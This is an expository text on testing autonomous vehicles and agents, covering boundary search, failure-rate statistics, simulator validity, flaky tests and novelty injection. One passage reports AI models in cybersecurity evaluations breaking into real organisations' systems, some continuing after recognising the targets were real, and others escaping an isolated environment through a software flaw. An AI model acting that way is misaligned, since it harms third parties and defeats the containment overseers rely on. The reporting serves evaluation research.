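Search programs also find many failures that aren't the system's fault or that duplicate other failures. Li and colleagues collected several cases in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. In one, reviewers manually examined 192 accidents found by the tool AV-Fuzzer and attributed 151 to the other vehicles. In another, 52 accidents found by the tool DoppelTest represented only four distinct situations, because the rest differed only in objects that shouldn't have affected the car's driving.

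### Searching for the boundary

A tester learns little from a test that the system is certain to pass or certain to fail. Boundary search therefore looks for the conditions where the outcome changes. This is easy when only one condition varies. Suppose the car merges safely into 10-second gaps and unsafely into 2-second ones. A tester could locate the change to within a tenth of a second by trying 81 evenly spaced gaps, or in seven runs by repeatedly halving the interval.

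With many factors, the boundary is a surface and halving no longer works. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) describe in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, is a response to this problem at military test ranges. The dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* reports that naval test facilities used the tool to find what in the environment triggers faults in the safety behaviour of undersea vehicles. It defines a performance boundary as a place where a small change in the test leads to a large change in behaviour. A patent, *Determining performance of autonomy decision-making engines*, sets out the steps of a search of this kind:

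1. Testers enter the mission, the environment and the vehicle. For a harbour survey, they might let the current vary from 0 to 2 knots and place an obstacle 10 to 200 metres from the route.
2. The program simulates some of these scenarios, choosing them with a surrogate model, a cheap approximation of how the vehicle's software performs. It can therefore concentrate its runs where they promise to be informative.
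3. It groups the scenarios by score. Where two similar scenarios fall into different groups, a boundary must lie between them.
4. It ranks the scenarios by their distance from a boundary. The closest are candidates for a field test or for changes to the software.

This suits a test range that can run only a few live tests. If the vehicle avoids an obstacle at 62 metres in simulation but hits it at 58, live runs at those two distances also check whether the simulated boundary is in the right place.

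*Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) borrows a method from robot navigation to plan the movements of the other road users. The program grows a tree of possible movements and extends it towards the border between collisions and near-collisions. The crashes it finds may still include some that no car could have avoided. *ScenePilot* (2026) treats the limit of what a car could physically survive as another boundary. It trains the other road users to produce situations that are risky for the car under test but physically survivable, keeping behaviours whose risk score is at least δ and whose feasibility score is at least zero. A failure in such a situation is more useful to an engineer than an unavoidable one, although some survivable situations may still leave no reasonable driver enough time to react.

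### Which tests tell autopilots apart

The halving method works only if a single boundary separates safe merges from unsafe ones. Many test methods depend on the same assumption, that a system which passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues checked whether it holds for eight openly available autopilots.

In these tests, the car approaches a point where its path meets that of a vehicle with priority, which is travelling at the speed limit. A stationary vehicle blocks the car's way some distance beyond that point. The car can wait, or accelerate across and stop behind the stationary vehicle. One test counts as harder than another if it leaves the car fewer safe ways to drive.

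An example with invented values shows which tests are informative. The car is 20 metres from the meeting point at 5 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², and the speed limit is 50 km/h. It can reach the meeting point in 2.6 seconds, at about 10 m/s. Ignoring vehicle lengths, going first is safe only if the other vehicle is at least 36 metres away and the stationary one is at least 10.5 metres beyond the point. If the other vehicle is more than 56 metres away, the car can get there first without changing speed, so passing is not evidence of good judgement. Tests with the other vehicle between 36 and 56 metres away show whether the car recognises an opportunity to go first, and tests below 36 metres show whether it waits.

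The table gives failures as a share of the test cases.

| Autopilot | Merge: went when it should have waited | Junction with yield signs: went when it should have waited | Failed an easier test after passing a harder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 55.4% | 3.9% of lane changes |
| Autoware | 18.0% | 61.2% | None found |
| Carla | 9.0% | 47.5% | None found |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 58.1% | None found |
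| InterFuser | 5.1% | 65.5% | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes |
| MILE | 9.5% | 60.3% | 7.3% at traffic lights |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | 71.5% | 4.2% of merges |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | Failed from every starting state | 4.9% of merges |

The merging tests separate the autopilots best, with failure rates that differ by a factor of almost 40. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight did similarly badly. Apollo had a low failure rate at merging, but in another 12.7 per cent of merges it waited when it could safely have gone, which a test that checked only for collisions would not have detected.

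Five of the eight autopilots failed easier tests after passing harder ones. These include all four that use a neural network to go directly from sensor data to driving (the last four rows), but only one of the four built from separate modules. For these five, passing the most difficult solvable test doesn't show that they would pass the easier ones. A search that looks for the boundary between passing and failing by repeatedly halving the interval may never test the easier conditions where they fail.

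The autopilots were also inconsistent, which undermines coverage. In one run, Carla's autopilot started at 5 m/s and crossed safely. When the testers started a new run from a moment partway through that one, with the same speed and the same positions for both vehicles, the autopilot accelerated more gently and crashed. All eight autopilots showed such inconsistencies when accelerating, and seven did when braking. Apollo, for example, needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had already slowed to that speed while braking from 30 m/s.

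Li and colleagues conclude that autopilots should be designed to be consistent, because a few tests could then cover many situations. That seems right, but part of the inconsistency may come from how the paper describes a state. A car already braking hard differs from one cruising at the same speed, which still has to notice the obstacle and apply its brakes. At 27.5 m/s, one second of delay would account for the whole 26 metres. Whatever the cause, the run from 30 m/s didn't cover the start from 27.5 m/s.

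The percentages describe simulated tests concentrated near the boundary, so they are not estimates of how often these autopilots would fail on a road.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

To estimate a failure rate, testers need a sample of trials as they occur in use. If a fleet has completed *n* independent merges without a wrong decision, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To claim at most one wrong merge in 100,000, testers therefore need about 300,000 merges without an error. A fleet that merges 1,000 times a day would take 300 days to complete them, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the software changes.

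The test can continue after an error, but it needs more trials. To support the same claim, the testers need about 474,000 trials with one wrong merge and 630,000 with two. They have to fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that starts again after each failure will eventually get 300,000 clean merges in a row even from a system whose error rate is higher than claimed.

Good systems will also often fail the test. A system that makes one error in 200,000 merges, half the claimed rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 merges without an error. Even a system with a tenth of the claimed error rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

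Independence is hard to achieve. If the fleet makes its 300,000 merges at the same 50 places, the testers learn a lot about those places, but a fault that depends on the shape of the road could still occur somewhere they haven't tested.

For rarer failures, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Li and colleagues cite a required level of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To show this, testers would need 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous driving by 1,000 cars. They also cite a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that it would take more than 11 billion miles to show that a car causes 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. Showing that it merely matches them would take less driving. Sparrow and colleagues point out that military engineers already rely on analysis to accept explosives whose chance of a catastrophic failure is below one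 in a million, because nobody could test such a figure directly.

### From a search to a failure rate

Searches find failures much faster because they choose conditions likely to cause them, so the share of runs that fail overstates how often failures happen in real use. Suppose a search program makes the van brake violently in 500 of 1,000 simulated runs, and the car crashes in 100 of those and in none of the others, a crash rate of 10 per cent. If vans brake like this in only 1 of 10,000 real merges, violent braking causes a crash in 0.0001 × 0.2 of real merges, or one in 50,000. The raw figure is 5,000 times too high for this kind of crash.

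The correction is called importance sampling. Testers weight each run by

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is how often condition x occurs in use and q(x) is how often the search chose it. In the example, though, the correction reveals another problem. The 500 ordinary runs were all clean, but 500 clean runs only show that the failure rate in ordinary traffic is below about 0.6 per cent. This uncertainty is 300 times as large as the rate of one in 50,000. The search has measured one rare danger quite well and said almost nothing about the rest of the driving.

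Subset simulation estimates the rate of rare failures in stages. If the gap to the van falls below one second in 1 of 100 merges, falls below 0.3 seconds in 1 of 100 of those, and ends in a crash in 1 of 10 of those, the crash rate is 1 in 100,000 merges. Testers can estimate each of these three rates with a few thousand runs if they start from a realistic mix of merges.

Many published scores don't weight test conditions by how often they occur in real use. Li and colleagues criticise a public leaderboard for the Carla simulator because it adds up failures from easy, hard and impossible tests without relating the number of each to real traffic. A car can therefore move up the leaderboard by improving in situations that rarely arise.

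### How often conditions occur in use

Both corrections need the operating distribution, meaning how often each condition occurs in service. The 3/n rule needs it too, because its trials have to come from that distribution. Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems the distribution is likely to be unknown, even when no enemy is trying to cause failures, and that statistical sampling therefore cannot solve the problem of too many states.

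Others estimate it from recorded traffic. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues used large collections of recordings to model how people drive, trained the other vehicles in their tests to behave dangerously at critical moments, and weighted the results to reflect normal traffic. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This is a good answer to much of the objection for a taxi service that has driven the same streets for years, because its operator can count how often vans cut in, how often it rains and how often the two coincide.

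The objection is strongest for rare conditions and new uses. A million recorded trips will probably contain no example of something that happens once in 10 million trips. The recordings also show how people behave around human drivers, and they may treat a driverless car differently, for instance by stepping out in front of it because they expect it to stop. A company that runs a language-model agent can log every request, which is a better record than most fleets have, but users change what they ask for as they learn what the agent can do. In a war, past frequencies may mislead testers, because an enemy who discovers that a vehicle overlooks mines near rocks will lay them there.

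Even a moderate error in the distribution of conditions can change whether a system passes. Suppose a car makes one wrong merge in a million by day and one in 10,000 at night. If 5 per cent of its merges are at night, the overall rate is about 6 in a million, and the car meets a limit of one in 100,000. If the operator extends its hours and the share rises to 20 per cent, the overall rate is about 21 in a million and the car fails, even though its day and night error rates are the same as before.

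Testers can guard against this by reporting a separate rate for each condition, so that anyone with a different mix of conditions can recalculate the overall rate. This requires much more testing if every condition has to meet the limit by itself, since day and night would then each need 300,000 clean merges. But separate rates would have shown the operator which hours to avoid.

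## Simulators and test ranges as stand-ins for the environment

Nobody is likely to drive 300,000 merges on a test track to support one claim, so most of the runs take place in a simulator. A simulator is a program that implements the environmental model, so errors in the model carry over into the verdict. If the model gives the asphalt too much grip, for example, every simulated car stops sooner than a real one would.

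In simulation, testers also cannot check the environmental model against ground truth. They read the position of every simulated object from the program's memory, and these positions match the model because they come from it, even if the actual road looks quite different.

Birchler and colleagues call the difference between simulated and real conditions the reality gap. They list several things that simulators reproduce badly, including the torque of motors, the noise and delay of sensors, and reflections in rendered images. For a merge, the behavior of other drivers may matter more than any of these. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, note that developers typically model the vehicle under test in great detail and the surrounding traffic more simply. One common choice for that traffic is the intelligent driver model,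 a set of equations that calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed, the gap ahead and a few limits. A van that follows the basic form of these equations reacts immediately to any car that pulls in front of it, so a car that forces its way in will avoid a collision more often than it would among distracted drivers.

### From pure simulation to public roads

Testers can replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step. The table shows what each kind of test can reveal about a merge before the cones.

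| Test | What is real | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | The driving software | Which gaps the car accepts in thousands of combinations of conditions | Whether real sensors would detect the cones |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the car's onboard computer, and sometimes its sensors | Whether the decision arrives in time when the computer is busy | Whether the car moves as the simulator predicts |
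| Mixed live and virtual | Also the car itself, on an empty track; the cones and the van exist only as data | Whether the car can carry out the merge it chose, without endangering anyone | Whether its sensors would detect a real van |
| Closed track | Also the cones and the van | Perception, decision and movement together | How ordinary drivers would react |
| Public road | Everything | How the car decides among people who don't know about the test | What it would do in conditions that didn't occur |

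Some fast simulators skip the sensors and give the software the true position of every object, so they can test selection but not perception.

Mixed tests are useful for dangerous situations, because a car can't hurt anyone by hitting a virtual van. Birchler and colleagues describe a version for drones called world-in-the-loop simulation, which combines sensor data from real and simulated surroundings. The real and simulated data are hard to keep consistent. For example, a virtual van has to hide the real hedge behind it from every sensor at once. If the van appears in the camera image but the lidar measures the distance to the hedge, the car receives contradictory data that a real van would not produce, and the testers learn little from its decision.

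Military testers classify tests as live, virtual or constructive. In the usual definitions, real people operate real equipment in a live test, real people operate simulated equipment in a virtual test, and a constructive test simulates both. These terms fit autonomous systems poorly because they depend on what the people are doing, while the same planning software can run in a real vehicle or a simulated one. It is clearer to state separately whether the inputs to perception, reasoning and selection were real.

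Test tracks are also stand-ins for real roads. Their lane markings are fresh, the other drivers follow a script, and nobody is in a hurry. The track's builders chose which road features to include, just as a programmer does for a simulator.

Moving from one kind of test to the next also helps testers locate errors. If the car merges well in pure simulation but too late with the real computer in the loop, the likely cause is timing. If it fails only on the closed track, they should suspect the simulated sensors or the simulated motion.

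### Validating a simulator for decisions

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) covers the verification, validation and accreditation of simulations. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, and validation checks that it represents the real world well enough for its purpose. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulation for a specific use. A simulator accredited for predicting braking distances still needs separate evidence before anyone uses it to judge how a vehicle merges into traffic.

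Comparing a simulator's images with photographs and its braking distances with measured ones does not show whether a self-driving car will make the same decisions in the simulator as on the road. Simulated traffic cones might look perfect to a person but lack the slight camera noise that affects a neural network. A crude image may be good enough if the car merges at the same point as it would on the road. A one-metre error in braking distance is harmless when the nearest van is 40 metres away, but it can change whether a decision is judged safe when the van is 2 metres away.

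A validation for decisions could proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, the testers write down which decisions they want to study and how large a difference they will tolerate.
2. They run the real vehicle in conditions spread across its domain, with extra runs where its decision is likely to change, and they repeat each run.
3. They rebuild each run in the simulator from the measured positions, weather and timing. Birchler and colleagues mention a tool called Surrealist that does this for drone flights.
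4. They compare the world model, the decision and the outcome separately. Suppose the simulated car overlooks a van but happens to merge safely, as the real car did. The outcomes match, but the simulator has still misrepresented the car's perception.

The guidebook also covers methods for comparing predicted probabilities with live tests that have two possible results, such as pass and fail. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will merge correctly in 90 per cent of runs, but the car does so in only 14 of 20 live runs. If the prediction were right, a result this poor would occur about 1 per cent of the time, so the simulator is probably wrong. A result of 16 out of 20 would be consistent with the prediction, but also with a true rate below 60 per cent. Twenty live runs can therefore expose a very poor simulator but can't confirm that a simulator is accurate.

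The number of real tests used to check a simulator can limit what simulated miles prove. Suppose a car completes 300,000 simulated merges without an error. That supports a failure rate below one in 100,000 on the road only if almost none of those merges would have failed in reality. If the testers repeat 300 of them with a real car and all succeed, they can conclude only that fewer than about 1 per cent would have failed, a bound 1,000 times too high. To support the claim by counting outcomes alone, they would need 300,000 successful real merges, which would be enough to support it without the simulator.

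They can do better by comparing measurements. If the simulated and real distances to the van never differ by more than half a metre, and the car keeps at least 3 metres away in every simulated merge, the passing results from simulation become much more credible. This reasoning works only if the simulator's errors stay small, so it fails if the real car sometimes doesn't detect the van at all.

### The same scenarios in two simulators

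In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) measured how often a verdict changes when the same scenario runs in a different simulator. They tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. A search program generated 400 dangerous scenarios in each of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and the researchers then ran each set in the other simulator. They called a scenario unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect the danger.

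| Scenarios | Changed from unsafe to safe | Changed from safe to unsafe | All changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | 151 of 229 | 38 of 171 | 189 of 400 (47%) |
| Generated in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan | 24 of 236 | 0 of 164 | 24 of 400 (6%) |

The two simulators were not interchangeable, although they originally produced almost the same number of unsafe scenarios, 229 and 236. In 106 of the 151 scenarios that became safe, the verdict changed because the car and the pedestrian moved differently and no longer came close to each other, not because the system detected the pedestrian. In the other 45, and in the 38 that became unsafe, detection worked in one simulator and failed in the other.

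The choice of simulator would also have affected what engineers tried to repair. In PreScan, most unsafe scenarios involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h, whereas in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed best explained the failures. In both simulators, every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more was unsafe, but this was the only pattern they shared.

These percentages probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary traffic, because the search program looked for dangerous situations, where a small difference can change the verdict. On the other hand, Borg and colleagues had removed buildings and shadows to make the two scenes as similar as possible. They recommend testing in more than one simulator.

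Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, only 47 per cent of the failures also occurred in the others. When the search ran each test in two simulators and favoured tests with consistent results, the figure rose to 70 per cent. They assumed that a failure in all three simulators was a true defect and treated the remaining failures as products of the simulator. But if only one simulator models loose gravel, a failure that occurs only in that simulator may be a real defect.

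Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, compared fast, simplified simulators with slower ones that model sensors and physics in more detail. The verdicts matched in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for another. This sounds like reasonable agreement, but most scenarios passed in both simulators, and much of it could be chance. From the precision and recall figures in the paper, one can calculate that two unrelated simulators with the same failure rates would agree about 77 and 67 per cent of the time. On these scenarios, then, the fast simulator gave almost no information about which ones would fail in the detailed one. (The paper's text conflicts with the same figures over which system had the lower agreement, and over whether the fast simulator more often missed failures or reported false ones.)

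Their tool predicts where the two simulators will agree and uses the fast one only in those cases. In the same time, it found about twice as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, though these were confirmed only in the detailed simulator, not with a real car. The researchers also took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and that the tool had not sent to the detailed one, and reran them in the detailed simulator. There, 20 per cent of the emergency-braking tests and 16 per cent of the lane-change tests failed. The tool is therefore good at finding failures, but a pass in the fast simulator is weak evidence of safety.

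Comparisons with real vehicles are more expensive. In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues selected simulated scenarios and repeated them with a driverless car on a test track in California. Roughly 60 per cent of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90 per cent of the safe ones were safe there too. Both figures are rough because there were so few track runs. *SensoDat* (2024) mentions that drones behaved differently in real and simulated tests, but gives no figures.

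### Different results from the same simulator

Two runs of the same test in one simulator can also give different verdicts. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on an unchanged program. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe repeatable execution as a key assumption behind simulation-based testing.

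Simulated driving tests can be flaky, meaning that the same test can give different results when repeated. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites an investigation that found a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator to be potentially flaky, for reasons including software bugs and the rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate of only 1 to 5 per cent, depending on what counts as a failure.

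Random results in even 5 per cent of tests can mislead testers. If 50 of 1,000 tests each pass at random half the time, about 25 verdicts will change between two runs of the same software. A team that installs an update between the runs may credit or blame the update for all 25 changes.

The variation can come from the simulator or from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) among the causes in simulators. It also describes a lift controller whose decisions vary between identical runs of a repeatable simulator, because the controller uses a randomised search to assign the lifts. To separate the two causes, testers can record the inputs to the decision software and replay them several times. If the decisions still vary, the cause is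 the software or the computer running it. Testers should then report the variation as a finding, since the real system may vary in the same way.

When Borg and colleagues tested a warning system in the simulator Pro-SiVIC, about one message in five never reached the system because the receiving program was too slow. They ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result, and they found that the lost messages then made no difference.

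The researchers who found 1 to 5 per cent of tests flaky discarded those tests. This makes a dataset tidier but may remove the most informative cases, since a small random disturbance is most likely to change the result when the car only just passes or fails. It is better to keep the flaky tests, repeat them and report how often each one fails, as with software agents. Repetition takes a lot of computation, so *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) investigates whether machine learning can identify flaky tests from fewer runs.

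### One mistake in the training data, simulator and oracle

Running a test many times, or in several simulators, doesn't help if all the runs depend on the same mistake. This can happen when a single model of the environment supplies the training data, the simulator and the oracle.

Suppose that in the model a car can brake at 6 m/s² on wet asphalt. On the street with the cones, years of traffic have polished the surface, and the true figure is 4 m/s². The car is travelling at 50 km/h and takes half a second to respond.

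1. Engineers train the planning software in simulated traffic with the figure of 6. It learns that it can wait until it is 23 metres from an obstacle before it reacts.
2. The testers' simulator uses the same figure, so the simulated car stops just before the cones.
3. The oracle calculates the latest acceptable point from the same figure. It also gets 23 metres, and it passes the car.
4. On the actual street, the car needs 31 metres. It hits the cones at about 29 km/h.

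The methods in earlier sections don't reveal that the simulated wet asphalt has too much grip. Testing more combinations doesn't help, because the wet asphalt has the same error in all of them. The car also passes a metamorphic test, because it brakes earlier on a wet road than on a dry one. Even a second simulator will produce the same result if it loads the same description of the road.

The next table shows what happens if only one component uses the correct figure.

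| Component with the correct figure | Result of the test | Does the mistake show? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car reacts at 23 metres, stops in time and passes | No |
| Oracle | The simulated car stops in time, but the oracle expected it to react at 31 metres | Yes, as a failed test |
| Simulator | The simulated car hits the cones | Yes, as a crash |
| Training data | The car reacts at 31 metres and passes | Only if the oracle also rejects needlessly early braking |

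To find such mistakes, testers need a simulator or an oracle that draws on an independent source. A second team is not enough if it copies the figure from the same handbook. Measuring one real emergency stop on the wet street would reveal this error, which any number of simulated stops would miss. The testers would still have to suspect that the surface mattered, or happen to test there.

Standardisation is useful, but it makes shared errors more likely. Geller and colleagues report that the same model of a human driver behaved consistently in three simulators, which shows that developers can move such a model between programs without changing its behaviour. But if the simulated drivers brake too readily for a merging car, they will do so in all three simulators, so a result that appears in all three may still be wrong.

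### Stand-ins for a software agent's environment

A language-model agent works mostly with other software, so testers can often give it the real calendar program or a copy of the real database. This avoids many of the physical inaccuracies of driving simulators. But Huo and colleagues point out that testing a complete task usually requires a deployed or nearly deployed environment. They add that it is hard to check everything an agent may have changed, such as files, database entries and outside services.

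Testers therefore often replace some of the tools with imitations. According to Huo and colleagues, these should reproduce both the tool's behaviour and the effect of its description on the agent's reasoning. They should also sometimes fail. For example, a real calendar may save a booking but respond so late that the agent books the meeting again. Testers won't discover this problem if their imitation calendar always responds immediately.

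Testers may also be wrong about where the stand-in ends and the real world begins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes such a case. To test how well its Claude models can break into computers, Anthropic gives them a made-up scenario in which they have to find a piece of secret information hidden on another machine.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, left machines in the tests connected to the internet. The testers assumed that the test environment was sealed off and contained only fictional targets, and they told the models that it was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected in total.

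As a result, those six runs, which were meant to test whether a model could defeat defences that the testers had designed, instead showed what it did to real systems, some of which had weak passwords. A scorer that counted successful break-ins would have given credit for attacks on real companies. In the terms of the lane-closure example, attacking was the expected decision according to the environmental model but a serious mistake according to ground truth.

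The runs are also hard to use as evidence about the models' judgement, because the testers had given the models false information. Anthropic adds that such tests commonly include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance isn't clear evidence that it is real. But the false information doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on, whereas a different model, in a different scenario, stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from this contrast, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

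Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (whether they act as people intend). The company was judging its own tests and models, and was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic also says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the tests live, could have revealed the problem earlier.

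Such checks might not have been enough in a case that OpenAI disclosed nine days earlier. According to Anthropic's account, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Unlike a simulated car, a software agent may be able to leave its test environment, because the barriers around it are software too.

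## Conditions that nobody put in the model

The testers whose models escaped through an unknown software flaw had no entry for that flaw in their description of the test environment. The same problem can occur on a road. Suppose a water main bursts near the cones on a dry afternoon and covers the left-hand lane with 40 centimetres of water. The testers' model of that street has entries for rain, potholes and a wet or dry surface, but none for standing water, so they can't use it to describe the flooded lane ahead of the car.

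### Untested conditions, untested combinations and missing variables

People also use the word "unforeseen" for two milder problems, which have different remedies.

| Problem | Example at the closed lane | Expected decision | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested condition | Wind of 60 km/h, which the model includes, although no run had more than 30 | Already derived | Run the test |
| Untested combination | Heavy rain, a late roadworks message and a working excavator, which the testers tried only in pairs | Can be derived, though rules may conflict | Run it, or search for combinations that cause failures |
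| Missing variable | Water from the burst main | None, or a wrong one | Find out that the variable matters |

Strictly, a condition is unanticipated only if the model lacks a variable needed to describe it. Untested combinations are very common, because even tests that cover every pair of values miss many triples, but a tester can describe any of those triples using the model's variables and work out what the car should do.

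The oracle may still return a verdict when the model lacks a variable. The testers' record of the flooded afternoon will read "dry, right-hand lane closed, left-hand lane empty", and the expected decision is to merge. The oracle therefore fails a car that stops before the water and passes one that drives into it. A tester who notices the water can discard the verdict but has nothing to replace it with, because nobody has decided what depth of water the car may drive through or whether it may mount the pavement to avoid it. The testers can still decide, but they will already have seen what the car did.

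The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) wants developers and commanders to have assurance that a system will perform dependably even in situations that differ significantly from any that testers tried. To check this, evaluators need standards that don't depend on the details of the situation.

### Noticing, stopping and asking for help

Testers can apply three common standards without knowing the right answer: the system should notice that something is unfamiliar, reach a low-risk state, and ask a person for help. But a system can meet any one of these standards and still make a bad decision.

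It is difficult to score how well a system notices conditions missing from its model, because every scene is new in some respect. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains something that calls for unusual behaviour. A detector that flags 90 per cent of such scenes, and 1 per cent of ordinary ones, will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. A car that brakes at each alarm would be unusable. A car may also detect water on the road and still drive into it.

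For a road vehicle, the low-risk state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, is usually a stop, preferably out of traffic. But stopping is dangerous on a level crossing, in front of a fire station or where water is rising. During a flood in Atlanta in May 2026, a passenger said that her robotaxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Similarly, an undersea vehicle that surfaces when its situation is unclear may come up under a ferry, and a software agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave two incomplete databases.

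The risk of a stop also depends on how long it lasts. If a car standing in a live lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit, and driving on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, stopping is safer only if help arrives within about ten minutes. The tester cannot judge whether a stop was low-risk without information about the surroundings, which the model lacks.

An autonomous car can get help from a remote agent only if one is free to answer. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and ten agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request. The agents can handle 1,200 requests an hour, so a car rarely waits long. Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and each moving car asks six times an hour. The queue grows until 600 cars are waiting and the other 200 send 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the agents can answer. Each car then waits half an hour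 for help. Testers who tried a single car at a single junction with failed lights would have seen a prompt reply and passed the car.

### The unknown and hazardous

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers vehicles that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
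|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

An earlier version of the standard called area 3 "unknown unsafe". The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 acceptably small. When developers discover a hazardous scenario through analysis or testing, it moves from area 3 to area 2. If they then improve the vehicle enough, the scenario moves to area 1. They can also keep the vehicle away from such scenarios by narrowing its operational design domain.

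Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3, so developers have to argue from indirect evidence that it is small. For example, they may show that long drives on public roads rarely turn up anything new and dangerous. A scenario counts as unknown if the developers don't know about it, even if other people do. The water company could have told them how often its mains burst. Developers can shrink area 3 without any test runs by asking road crews, firefighters and bus drivers what goes wrong on a street.

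### Changing the rules without telling the developers

Testers can also create conditions that the developers don't know about. In novelty injection, one team builds the system and a separate team secretly changes the task.

DARPA used this method in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reports that some teams produced the novelties and others built agents to detect, characterise and accommodate them. The novelties fell into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

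*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes one of the test tasks, a game of Monopoly in which an outside team's agent plays against three simpler programs. The evaluators draw on about 45 to 50 novelties, which might add a new kind of object or change an attribute of an existing one, such as the rent on a square. They keep the program that generates these novelties secret. The agent must signal when it is confident that something has changed. The evaluators record whether and how soon it does so, and how much its share of wins changes. They expect developers not to exploit superficial clues, such as a change in the format of the game data.

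*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluator's results for one team's agent. In each trial of 100 games, the evaluator introduced a novelty during one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. Before the novelties, the agent won 76 per cent of its games. The table gives the results for easy, medium and hard novelties, in that order.

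| What changed | Detection accuracy | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Class of object | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Attribute | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Representation | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

Detecting a change and coping with it were largely separate abilities. The agent missed most of the medium and hard changes of representation but won slightly more often than before. It detected nearly half of the hard changes of class but won only 29 per cent of those games, hardly more than the 25 per cent that four equal players would each win. No competing agent detected more than 24 per cent of those changes, yet one won 43 per cent of the games. A tester who judged these agents' decisions by their detection rates would have ranked them wrongly.

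The share of wins, too, depends on how hard the game is under the new rules as well as on how well the agent copes with them. It rose to 94 per cent after the medium attribute changes, probably because the new rules made the game easier for this agent. Evaluators could separate the two effects by comparing the agent with a player who knows the new rules, much as AIProbe compares an agent with a planner.

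Evaluators also have to decide when to measure performance. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes a test environment for such agents, measures performance before the change, immediately after it, and again once the agent has had time to adapt. An agent playing Monopoly can lose a few games while it learns, but a car in front of a flooded lane has to respond correctly on its first attempt.

*NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical puzzles, gives more weight to coping with novelty than to detecting it, because an agent has to get its task done. This makes sense for puzzles, where giving up achieves nothing. In dangerous work, an agent that notices a problem and gives up may have made the best decision. A scoring scheme in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) allows for this. An agent scores 1 if it completes the mission, 0.5 if it detects the novelty accurately and aborts, and 0 if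 it fails, which includes causing friendly casualties. But an agent with a 60 per cent chance of success will score more on average by going ahead than by aborting, even if every failure kills soldiers on its own side. Evaluators who think that too reckless could give failures a negative score.

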